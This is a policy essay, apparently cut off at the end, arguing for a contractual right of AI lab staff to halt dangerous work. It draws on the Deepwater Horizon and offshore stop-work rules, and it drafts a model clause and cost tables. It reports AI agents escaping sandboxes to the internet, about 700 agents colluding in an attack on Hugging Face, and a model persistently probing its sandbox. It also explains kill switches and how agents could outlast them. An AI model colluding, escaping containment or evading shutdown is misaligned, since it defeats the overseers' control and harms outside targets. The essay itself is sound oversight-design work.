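Contractors are often in a weaker position because the client can stop hiring them. In 2012, an explosion on an oil platform owned by Black Elk Energy killed several workers. All 24 people on board worked for contractors. Federal investigators found that they had not stopped work because they feared losing their jobs, according to the *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) by the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents.

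Sometimes contractors have no stop-work authority. In 2007, five workers died in a fire while painting the inside of a water tunnel at a Colorado power plant. The contract let employees of the plant's owner, Xcel Energy, stop unsafe work in the tunnel, but did not give the painters the same authority.

Many workers hold back for more ordinary reasons. When the RAD Group asked people why they had not intervened, about 25% said the other person would become defensive or angry, and 20% said it would make no difference. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) used focus groups and found that workers also worried about their credibility, their job security and disagreements over how large the risk was. A written policy helped somewhat, because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping.

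People also consider the disruption a halt would cause. Water crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water or no other crew was free. At the Tosco refinery in California in 1999, four workers died in a fire while replacing a pipe on a unit that was still running. Managers said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that planning the job properly would have been more effective than relying on workers to stop it, because the pressure to carry on is greatest once work has started and a halt would leave contractors and equipment idle.

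According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026), many organisations install a cord but keep supervisors too busy to answer it, or treat every interruption as a missed production target. Workers then stop pulling the cord, even though it still works.

### Deepwater Horizon

BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by Transocean. Under Transocean's policy, everyone on board had "the obligation to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident". In *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, Bromwich (2011), then head of the agency that regulates offshore safety, told Congress what a federal panel had found about the accident.

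By 20 April 2010 the well was more than $58 million over budget, and the rig should have left for another well six weeks earlier. The crew was temporarily sealing the well. A cement barrier was supposed to keep oil and gas out, and the crew checked it with a "negative test", which simulates conditions in the well after the rig leaves.

The test showed different pressures in two pipes, a serious sign that the cement or the test had failed. The crew discussed it, ran a second test on one of the pipes, and attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded. At about 7:45 p.m., after watching that pipe for half an hour and seeing no flow, they accepted the test as a success. They missed several more warning signs and did not realise the well was flowing until 9:42 p.m. The first explosion came seven minutes later. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels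 of oil flowed into the Gulf over the next 87 days.

The panel concluded in BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) that the crew's failure to stop work after several hazards and warnings had contributed to the disaster, according to The Journalist's Resource. But it found no evidence that crew members knew about the multiple anomalies, as an extract published by leiss.ca (2011) shows. BP had not told Transocean about a series of its own decisions that added to the risk. The crew knew the test result was odd, but they probably did not know how many other reasons there were to distrust the cement.

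The CSB's investigators were more sympathetic and found that the crew did what made sense to them at the time, ISHN reported. Most front-line workers on the rig had said they were comfortable identifying hazards, but their supervisors were less sure, and one remarked that "they don't know what they don't know". Even under a good stop-work policy, a crew has no reason to stop if it believes a warning has an innocent explanation.

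The 2013 offshore rule came after the accident. In the CSB's view, it required much the same kind of programme as BP and Transocean already had. The CSB had three main criticisms of the rule.

US offshore safety rules give workers "the responsibility and authority" to stop work, so workers may be criticized if they halt a job and blamed if they don't. Some may therefore avoid looking closely for hazards. British and Norwegian offshore laws let workers elect safety representatives but do not require the representatives to stop work. In Norway, a representative can halt dangerous work and is not liable for what the halt costs the company.

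The CSB also thought workers should be able to stop work before danger is imminent. Rigs rely on several barriers, so losing one rarely causes an immediate disaster, but the loss should still justify stopping. Under that standard, someone on the Deepwater Horizon could have halted the job over the unexplained test result without having to predict a blowout.

Finally, the rule does too little to prevent retaliation. It also requires companies to consult their employees about safety, but not to consult contractors, who made up 118 of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon.

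### Where the comparison with AI weakens

As on the rig, staff saw a warning before the Hugging Face attack and let the work continue, and important information did not reach decision-makers. A right to stop work might have achieved little unless the employees who had it also knew what other teams had seen.

By the CSB's reasoning about lost barriers, the engineer could have objected to the restart on 8 July simply because nobody had shown that the test environment was now isolated. But the offshore rule's definition would have required her to expect death, serious injury or environmental damage, and stolen code is none of these.

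But a rig worker who stops a dangerous job may be saving his own life, whereas an AI researcher is usually protecting strangers. She may care about them a great deal, as the water crews cared about their customers, but those crews often carried on because of their customers' needs. Researchers at a lab can easily picture the people waiting for a new model, but they usually don't know whom it might harm.

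AI dangers can also develop slowly and out of sight. A Toyota worker sees a badly fitted part within a work cycle of about a minute, and soon learns whether pulling the cord was worthwhile. At OpenAI, two months passed between the agents' first note to each other and the break-in, and no single day was obviously the time to stop. If the engineer had kept the tests off, she might never have learned that she had prevented an attack, and her colleagues might have remembered only the delay.

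The evidence is often harder to judge at an AI lab as well. An arbitrator at a steelworks can bring in an expert to inspect a faulty crane. It is less clear who could settle whether a model's odd behaviour is a sign of danger, because specialists disagree and many of those who know the system work for the lab. The isolation of a test environment is easier to check, because staff can try to reach the internet from inside it, although failing to get out does not prove that the environment is secure. Stop-work authority therefore suits a poorly isolated test environment much better than a dispute over whether to build a more capable model at all.

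## What a contractual right to halt work would have to say

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives supervised by their boards decide whether to halt dangerous work. Neither company's published rules give ordinary staff that power, although OpenAI now expects some on-call teams to pause a run when they cannot rule out an alert. A contract could give employees a right to halt work, and its drafters could borrow most of the terms from existing rules. Enforcing it would be harder, because American employers can usually dismiss staff at will and withdraw their own policies.

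### Who can halt work now

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to continue developing or deploying a model. The board and the trust that appoints most of its directors usually learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the risk.

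The 2023 version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version promises a delay only for highly capable models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not matched them. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it sees fit. An employee who thinks a pause is overdue can therefore usually argue only that the company should choose to pause.

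Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The four-member committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever done so, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* The power to halt a release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

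OpenAI has since shown that it can halt work before a release. In August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. This was the company's first pause in parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The same announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes the closest thing to stop-work authority that any lab has made public. When a monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would have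 had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

This is a real improvement, but it starts with an automatic alert, so it does not cover an engineer who notices something the monitor has missed. OpenAI has also not said what happens to someone who pauses a run by mistake.

The rule also worked badly in September, when a research model got through a gap in its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but nobody stopped the run for about two and a half hours, although the limit was 30 minutes. OpenAI said the run had failed to stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

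In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction. Either a researcher or a monitoring system can give the instruction, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI does not seem to have said which researchers may give it, or whether they may stop another team's job. No large lab is known to give ordinary staff a right to halt work.

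### What the government could order

Congress has not given any agency a power designed to halt dangerous AI work. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend all or part of the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

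The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order would last up to 90 days and require a written finding of the facts and reasons. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding, and would have to lift it once the developer met the criteria in the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

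Employees could not demand an order, but one could still protect them. It would bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer break it. If a manager told an engineer to restart a suspended run, she could refuse, and California Labor Code section 1102.5 should protect her because the restart would actually violate federal law.

A companion proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Anthropic's draft bill would make a federal halt harder to obtain, because the Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Wiblin objects that this creates a single point of failure, and suggests letting state attorneys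 general go to the court as well.

A company whose chief executive alone can stop a project has the same weakness. A contractual right would give more people that power, but it would need limits that executives could accept.

### Who holds the right, and what they may halt

The broadest option is to let everyone halt work, including contractors, as the US offshore rule does. The narrowest is to leave the decision to a small group of trained on-call staff. A small group would probably make fewer mistakes and be easier to vet, which matters at a company worried about spies and saboteurs. But the person who sees the danger may not be in that group. At OpenAI, one team saw agents reach the internet in late May, and a different team handled the incident in July.

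A reasonable compromise would give the right to everyone who works on a project or on the systems it uses. Anyone else could ask the on-call staff to stop the project, and the staff would have to answer in writing within an hour. Contractors would need the same term in their own agreements, since employment contracts do not cover them.

The power should also depend on what the employee wants to halt:

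| Activity | Effect of a halt | Who might have the power |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Staff can usually run it again | One employee |
| Training run | Staff save the model and resume later | One employee |
| Internal use of a model | Colleagues lose a tool they may rely on | One employee for a single task or project; two for the whole company |
| Planned release | The launch slips | An employee can require a review; the board committee decides |
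| Product already on sale | Customers lose a service | Executives or the board committee |

An employee should arguably be able to block a release too, because a dangerous model is hard to recall once people have it. But a planned release normally leaves time for a review, while a test can go wrong overnight. Suddenly shutting down a product already on sale could itself be dangerous if a hospital or a power company depends on it.

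The employee should stop no more of any activity than she needs to. Section 8 allows orders that cover only certain users, purposes or channels of access. In July, OpenAI likewise stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters, then examined each job separately to decide whether it could safely resume.

### What the employee must believe

Section 8's standard of an imminent catastrophic risk is too demanding for an employee. The FRONTIER Act uses the same high threshold as SB 53, and a government should need a strong reason to suspend a company's work for months. A weaker reason can justify a halt of a day or two. Toyota's workers may pull the cord over any problem, but that rule would not suit a lab where some researchers think the company should not be building its next model at all.

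"Substantial and specific danger" lies between the two, and lawyers already know the phrase. But to meet that standard, the employee would have to predict who might be hurt, which the engineer could not do in July.

It would be easier to let employees halt work when a required safeguard is missing or unproven. OpenAI already requires research jobs that use AI agents to have an approved "safety case", a written argument for why the work is safe. If the safety case includes a claim that a sandbox has no internet connection but the logs record internet traffic, an employee can point to the contradiction without predicting an attack, and her colleagues can check it quickly.

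This ground is weak if the company writes vague safety cases, because employees would then have little to object to. The contract should therefore also let them halt work that they reasonably believe could cause serious harm to anyone, inside or outside the company. It should exclude general objections to the company's plans, which a two-day halt could not settle.

The contract can set different standards for keeping work stopped and for protecting the employee who stopped it. A reviewer should let the work restart if the concern is unreasonable. The employee should stay protected as long as she acted in good faith, even if her reasoning was poor. Otherwise, before stopping work, she would have to guess how a reviewer would judge her evidence.

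### One person or two, and for how long

One employee should be able to stop the work for a short time, perhaps 24 hours, without a second person's agreement, because a second person may be hard to find at three in the morning, and colleagues who have just finished a repair may not want to hear that it failed. Keeping the work stopped for longer should require somebody else's support, so that a single confused or malicious employee cannot idle an expensive project for long.

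Unlike a halt, a restart can usually wait until the next day. Requiring two people to approve it would prevent a project leader from resuming the work alone. Labs already use this kind of rule elsewhere. In 2024, Anthropic included approval by more than one person in its plans for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The contract also has to settle what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. If the work restarts automatically, managers have a reason to be slow, but if it stays halted, the employee may gain more power than anyone intended. The company decides who the reviewers are and how much time they have, so it should bear the consequences of their delay. Once a second person has supported a halt, the work should stay halted until somebody with authority decides otherwise.

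Employees should not be able to extend a halt indefinitely by repeating it. Section 8 forbids a second provisional order against the same work unless the facts are materially different, and a contract could use nearly the same words.

### Who reviews the halt and who may restart the work

The reviewer should not work on the project or report to anyone who leads it. A company's chief safety officer is a natural choice and probably knows the systems well. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also approves development decisions, and so might have to review their own. A board committee is more independent, but it might struggle to meet within a day and to read the logs.

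A small panel could combine these advantages. It might include an engineer from another part of the company, someone the board's safety committee chooses, and an outside expert who has agreed in advance to be available. To select the outside expert, the company could adapt Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its risk reports, which exclude anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with someone who works there. The rules also exclude groups whose revenue and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

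The employee's notice should state what evidence would satisfy her, just as an order under section 8 would have to state the criteria for lifting it. This narrows the dispute to something the security team can test, such as whether anyone can reach the internet from inside the sandbox, rather than whether the sandbox is "safe".

A finding that allows a restart should state what the reviewers checked, how they checked it, what they still do not know and who takes responsibility. "The team has fixed the problem" would not be enough. The employee who called the halt should see the finding and be able to attach a disagreement, but not to veto the restart, because a veto would let the halt last until she changed her mind. The board's safety committee should receive the finding and any disagreement.

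### Protecting the person who halts the work

A promise not to "retaliate" leaves too much to argue about. The contract should name the things that a company could take away:

- Pay and bonuses. The employee and her colleagues should lose nothing for the hours when the work is off.
- Equity. Vested units should stay hers, and unvested ones should continue to vest during the review.
- Tender offers. She should be able to sell on the same terms as colleagues with similar holdings.
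- Promotion. Somebody whose own targets did not suffer from the halt should write her next performance reviews.
- Immigration status. The company should continue to sponsor her visa and any application for permanent residence.

The company that issues or holds the equity should sign the promise about equity along with the employer. At OpenAI, a separate company held the staff's equity under its own founding documents, and a promise from the employer alone might not override those documents.

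An employee on an H-1B visa has 60 days to find another sponsor, normally starting after the last day for which the company pays her. If the contract keeps her on the payroll until a dispute over her dismissal is over, she gains time that a later award of damages could not give her.

The penalty for punishing a good-faith halt is harder to draft, because American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms whose purpose is to punish. California allows the parties to fix damages in advance if the sum was reasonable when they signed. A safer approach is to promise severance, as many executives' contracts do. The company would owe a set payment if it dismissed the employee within a year of a halt, unless it could prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The company could also write its managers' bonus plans so that anyone who punishes a halt loses that year's bonus.

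### Whether a court would enforce it

An employer and an employee can agree to limit at-will employment. The contract only has to forbid dismissing an employee for halting work in good faith, not guarantee anyone a job. It should expressly override the at-will term and be signed by someone with authority to change that term, since many offer letters allow only a named officer to change it.

A policy on the company's website would be much weaker than a contract. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers job security for as long as its business plans did not materially change. It withdrew the policy in 1992, although no such change had occurred, and some of the managers sued. California's Supreme Court sided with the company in 2000, holding that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, if it does not take away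 benefits that have already vested. A lab could probably withdraw a halt policy in the same way. A signed contract that neither party can change alone would be safer, and it should state that no change affects a halt that has already begun.

If the contract sends disputes to arbitration, a private arbitrator decides them instead of a court. Employees often have good reason to dislike this, because arbitration keeps misconduct out of public view and the employer usually has more experience with it. But a dispute over a halt needs a quick decision, and an arbitrator who has agreed to be on call could rule within days. The contract could require fast arbitration over whether work restarts and leave retaliation claims to the courts.

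An employee may recover little or nothing in damages if the company breaches this right. If the company restarts a dangerous test too early but does not punish her, she has lost no money, and she cannot normally claim for harm to strangers. If the company dismisses her, it could argue that the breach cost her only a week's pay, because it was free to end her at-will job a week later for some other reason. A severance payment fixed in the contract avoids much of that argument.

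She could instead ask for an injunction, a court order requiring the company to do something or stop doing it. California courts generally will not enforce a contract by ordering an employer to keep employing someone, although they can order reinstatement under some whistleblower laws. An order to keep a test halted is more plausible, but she would have to explain why money would not be an adequate remedy. She would also usually have to post security to cover the company's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. At an invented cost of $100,000 a day for idle computers, security for a 30-day order would be $3 million, as much as her vested equity.

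The contract could make an injunction easier to obtain by stating that an early restart causes harm that money cannot repair, and that the company will accept a nominal bond. Judges often give such terms some weight but do not have to follow them.

The Attorney General may be better placed than an employee to enforce the halt itself. SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework binding, so a lab could put the right to halt work in its framework as well as its contracts. If the lab then ignored a halt over a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could seek a penalty, and an employee who reported the breach should have protection under section 1102.5. The lab could still amend its framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

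Developers could also write a pause into their contracts with an outside auditor, to take effect if a model failed certain tests. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested this in 2023, according to Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* Developers that used the same auditor would face similar rules. An auditor can withdraw its approval publicly without putting an employee's job at risk.

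Staff could demand the right through an informal group of the kind that Scott Alexander proposes in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, and protest if the company took it away. A recognised union could put the right into a collective agreement, which the company generally could not change by itself before it expired.

### Whether a board may bind itself

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts a corporation under the direction of its board. In 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that the investment bank Moelis had restricted its board too much by agreeing to require its founder's approval for many board actions. Legislators changed the law that year to allow many such agreements with shareholders, but they did not mention employees.

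A right to halt one test for a few days would probably be lawful. Companies often sign contracts that limit what they can do, such as loan agreements that forbid them to sell a factory. The right would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if it let employees stop the company's main business indefinitely, because a court might say that the employees were doing the board's job.

Letting the board's safety committee end any halt should remove most of that risk, but it also means the right cannot protect the public from a board determined to go ahead. The directors would still have to make the decision themselves, in writing, after reading the employee's warning, so they could not later say that nobody had told them. A company that wanted a stronger commitment could put one in its corporate charter, which the board normally cannot amend without a shareholder vote.

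### What the company's systems must be able to do

A right to halt work is of little use if the employee has to ask a manager for the password. Her permissions should let her stop any job the contract covers, but neither she nor the project leader should be able to restart it alone. The permissions and the contract should match, because an employee who used her ordinary access to shut down machines might otherwise be accused of misusing it.

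Control Room shows how such a system can work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number linked to its approved safety case.
2. Each time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission.
3. A person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to stop the job.
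4. Control Room refuses the next check, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. The system can stop a job without relying on the job's own code, which is valuable if agents have interfered with that code. If Control Room itself breaks down, model output stops.

Staff also need a way to resume a training run after it is halted. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the other information needed to continue training from the same point. If they save one every hour, an immediate stop loses at most an hour's progress. An employee should be allowed, but not required, to wait for the next checkpoint if the danger is not urgent.

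A halt should automatically preserve the logs, including any messages between agents. A team that rebuilds a broken system before copying its records may destroy evidence reviewers need. The system should also record who stopped the job, who looked at the evidence and who approved the restart. Those records would help an employee prove retaliation or the company show that a halt was not in good faith.

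Stopping AI agents takes more than switching off the model. Control Room leaves the job's code running, so a program an agent has already started might continue, and a password the agent has copied would still work. Staff therefore have to cut the job's network access, cancel its passwords and look for anything the agents have left on other machines. OpenAI said in July that one new model often kept looking for ways around its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user.

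Abruptly stopping AI agents that are working inside the company could leave a database half-changed. The system should let them finish or reverse a step, but only if someone is satisfied that the step is harmless.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and can no longer reach any systems. The organisation should test agents in groups as well as one at a time, because a drill with one agent would reveal little about how to stop many acting together. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

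### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to the company and the state.

1. An employee who works on a test, a training run or the internal use of a model, or on the systems that it uses, may stop that work without a manager's approval. She will stop no more than she believes necessary.
2. She may do so if she believes in good faith that a safeguard in the safety case is missing or unproven, or that the work could seriously harm anyone. Disagreement with the Company's general plans is not a ground.
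3. Within one hour, she will write down what she stopped, why, and what evidence would satisfy her. The Company will immediately send this notice to the Review Panel and to every team that runs or monitors the affected systems.
4. The halt lasts 24 hours. A second employee or any member of the Panel may extend it to 72 hours from the start if the concern is reasonable.
5. The Panel has three members. None of them works on the project or reports to its leaders, and at least one has no financial interest in the Company.
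6. After an extension, the work stays off until two members of the Panel sign a finding that the safeguard works or the danger has passed, and explain how they know. If they have not decided within 72 hours, the matter goes to the board's safety committee. The committee may end or prolong any halt in writing.
7. Nobody may halt the same work again on the same facts.
8. Neither the Company nor any affiliate that issues or holds equity will penalise an employee for a good-faith halt, even a mistaken one. This promise covers her job, pay, promotion, equity, access to tender offers and immigration sponsorship.
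9. If the Company dismisses her within 12 months of a good-faith halt, it will pay her 12 months' salary and vest all her equity, unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.
10. This clause overrides any at-will term and any equity document. Only a document that both sides have signed can change it. An arbitrator may order the Company to keep the work off.

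Suppose the engineer's contract included this clause, and the safety case for the tests included the claim that the agents had no internet access. OpenAI restarts the tests on Wednesday 8 July. At 10 a.m. she shuts them down. She writes that the agents reached the internet before the repair, that nobody has looked for other routes, and that she will be satisfied when the security team has tried and failed to get out of the sandbox.

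Her halt will end at 10 a.m. on Thursday unless somebody supports it. The colleagues who checked the repair think she is wrong. But her notice also goes to the team that saw agents reach the internet in late May, and one of its members recognises the problem and extends the halt. If OpenAI had sent the notice only to her own team, the tests might well have restarted on Thursday.

The extension runs until 10 a.m. on Saturday 11 July, the day the real break-in began. By then, the Panel has to sign a finding or pass the matter to the board's safety committee. If the Panel's members read the logs, they will probably see that the agents got back onto the internet on Wednesday, and will keep the tests paused. If they only ask the security team whether the repair worked, they could restart the tests before the break-in.

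If OpenAI then dismissed her on 31 July and could not prove that it would have done so anyway, it would owe her $300,000 in salary and $3 million in unvested equity, on the earlier assumptions about her pay. She would also keep her $3 million in vested units and could sell them in the next tender offer. If she had stayed for the two years left on her grant, she would have earned the same equity and $600,000 in salary, so the dismissal would cost her $300,000 if she did not find another job in that time.

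## What a halt would cost, and how the right could fail

Stopping a large AI project for a day can idle millions of dollars' worth of computing power. That cost is worth paying to prevent a disaster, but it adds up if employees often halt work by mistake. A right to halt work can also fail because nobody dares to use it.

### The price of one day

The rental price of the idle chips gives a simple estimate of what a halt would cost. On 28 November 2026, an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, leaving 100,000 of them idle for 24 hours would cost 100,000 × $2.95 × 24, or about $7.1 million.

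Suppose the work might cause $1 billion of harm, the damage threshold in SB 53. The halt pays for itself if it has at least a 0.71% chance of preventing that harm ($7.1 million divided by $1 billion). At a rent of $2 an hour, the halt would cost $4.8 million and the break-even chance would be 0.48%. H100 rents have risen 35% since January, according to data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

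Clusters have grown even faster. The largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. The size of the small test below is invented.

| What stops for 24 hours | H100s or equivalent | Cost | Chance of preventing a $1 billion harm at which the halt breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small test | 5,000 | $354,000 | 0.035% |
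| The largest data centre of September 2024 | 100,000 | $7.1 million | 0.71% |
| The largest data centre of May 2026 | 760,000 | $53.8 million | 5.4% |

The last row probably overstates the cost of halting one project, because a data centre can run many jobs at once, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out. As a rough check, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about $33 million a day for all of that work.

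However, the rental price could be too low. Harmon (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Will Pay $40 Billion to Rent 220,000 GPUs From a Rival* that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $7.78 per chip per hour. At that rate, idling 100,000 chips for a day would cost $18.7 million.

OpenAI has not said how many chips its July tests used. If it used 5,000 and the break-in cost everyone involved $20 million (both figures are invented), the engineer's one-day halt would have needed at least a 1.8% chance of preventing the break-in to justify its cost. Given what was in her logs, she could reasonably have put the chance higher.

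### What the sum leaves out

A halt prevents harm only if someone uses the time to find and fix the problem. If the tests restart unchanged the next morning, the halt will have cost the company $354,000 and delayed the break-in by only a day.

The calculation also leaves out delay. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year, or $126 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, delaying its launch would cost about $13 million a day in sales, nearly twice as much as idling 100,000 chips. Customers might also move to a rival. A one-day halt to an early test will rarely delay a launch, but a halt in the final week easily could.

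The chips don't have to sit idle during a halt. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for all its work and has more customer demand than it can meet. If it could move the chips from a halted test to paying customers within an hour or two, the halt would cost much less than estimated from the chips' rental price.

Harms can also be far larger than $1 billion. For a $10 billion harm, the break-even chance for 100,000 chips falls to 0.07%. But most of the harm would fall on outsiders, while the company pays for the halt. If a lab expected to pay for only a tenth of a $1 billion disaster, its break-even chance would be 7.1% instead of 0.71%. A lab that considers only its own finances will therefore halt work too rarely.

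### False alarms

Nobody has published a rate of mistaken halts at an AI lab, so the following numbers are assumptions. If 1,000 employees hold the right and each wrongly halts work once in 100 years, the company would have ten needless halts a year. If each halt idles 100,000 chips for a day, the halts would cost $70.8 million a year, or $48 million at the older price of $2 per chip-hour. Even at the higher cost, the right would pay for itself if it prevented one $1 billion disaster every 14 years.

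A company could reduce the cost by requiring two people for any halt, shortening the first halt, or giving the right to fewer people. Each change would also let some real dangers through. To compare them, assume that a second employee would support four in five justified halts but only one in five mistaken ones, and that a group of 100 on-call staff would see only 40% of the dangers that the full 1,000 would see.

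| Rule | Needless halts a year | Cost a year | Real dangers missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 24 hours | 10 | $70.8 million | 0 |
| Two people, 24 hours | 2 | $14.2 million | 20 |
| One person for 4 hours; a second can extend it to 24 | 10, of which 8 are short | $23.6 million | 20, after a 4-hour pause |
| One person from a group of 100, 24 hours | 1 | $7.1 million | 60 |

The zero in the first row means only that somebody stops every danger a holder notices. The two-person rule saves about $57 million a year compared with the rule in that row, but it fails to stop a fifth of those dangers. It is the better choice only if all the noticed dangers together would otherwise cause less than about $283 million of harm in an average year ($56.6 million divided by 0.2), equivalent to a $1 billion disaster every three and a half years.

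For tests on 5,000 chips, the costs are a twentieth as large, and the one-person rule is better even if such a disaster would happen only once in 70 years. So the length of the first halt should depend on the size of the job. A full day is reasonable for a small test. For a run that fills the largest data centre, a company might let one person halt work for four hours, which would cost about $9 million, and require a second person for anything longer.

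The four-hour rule costs more than the two-person rule, but it stops the work while the employee looks for support, an advantage the table barely shows. The engineer would have had to find that support on another team.

### Sabotage, grudges and leaks

A spy, or an employee angry about a missed promotion, could use the right to disrupt a rival's project. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that people might get jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

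A halt would be a poor way to sabotage a company. The model clause limits how long a halt can last and bans repeats, which keeps the damage small, and the company would know who had stopped the work. Someone with enough access to stop the work could do more damage by quietly corrupting a training run. Two people working together are a larger problem, since the model clause would let them stop 100,000 chips for 72 hours at a cost of $21 million. A company could suspend their right to halt work while it investigates, as long as people outside the project decide on the suspension.

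A grudge does not make a warning false, either, so reviewers should check the evidence before they consider the employee's motives.

Leaks are harder to prevent. A notice explaining how agents can escape is useful to an attacker, and under the model clause it goes to several teams and to a panel that may include an outsider. The company could put the technical details in a restricted file and let the outside expert read it only on the premises. It could still tell every team which system has stopped and what kind of failure the employee suspects. If it withheld even that, teams could be as poorly informed as they were in July.

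### Rivals and investors

Executives will object that competitors would keep working during a halt. Some theory supports this objection. In an economic model described by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more companies join the race. Executives under that pressure would resent any rule that slowed only their own lab.

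The objection is much stronger against a long pause than against a halt of one to three days. If all ten of the needless halts above affected the same project, it would lose ten days a year, or just under 3% of its time. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause in August 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI in that same quarter. This is only weak evidence that a lab can stop for two weeks without immediately falling behind, because a quarter's sales depend mostly on models trained earlier.

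The companies themselves appear to accept the objection for longer pauses. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. An employee's right to halt a test cannot make other companies slow down.

Investors who complained that Anthropic was wasting their money would have a weak case. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even at an ordinary company, Delaware courts generally leave business decisions to directors who are honest and well informed and have no personal stake in the outcome.

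Anthropic is selling its shares as a public benefit corporation. Its trust will still choose most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* therefore overstates the legal change when it suggests that a listing would probably force the company to choose between shareholders and its mission. Ordinary shareholders can still sell, though, and a falling share price affects executives and staff who own shares. A lab that adopts a halt right should describe it in its prospectus, so that investors know about it before they buy.

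### When the experts disagree

Researchers at the same lab can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. If any one of them can stop the work, the most worried person decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose any one of 20 people can halt a test that is in fact safe, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them halts it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring two people lowers the chance to 26%. But if the test is dangerous and each person has a 10% chance of noticing, a one-person rule would stop it 88% of the time, and a two-person rule only 61%.

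Colleagues talk to each other, so their judgements are not really independent, and a confident senior researcher might persuade all 20 that a test is safe. The model clause's focus on specific safeguards helps, because two researchers who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity can still agree on whether a sandbox has an internet connection. The objection is stronger when an employee stops work because she thinks it could cause serious harm, but no specific safeguard has failed, so those halts should get the quickest review.

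### A right nobody uses
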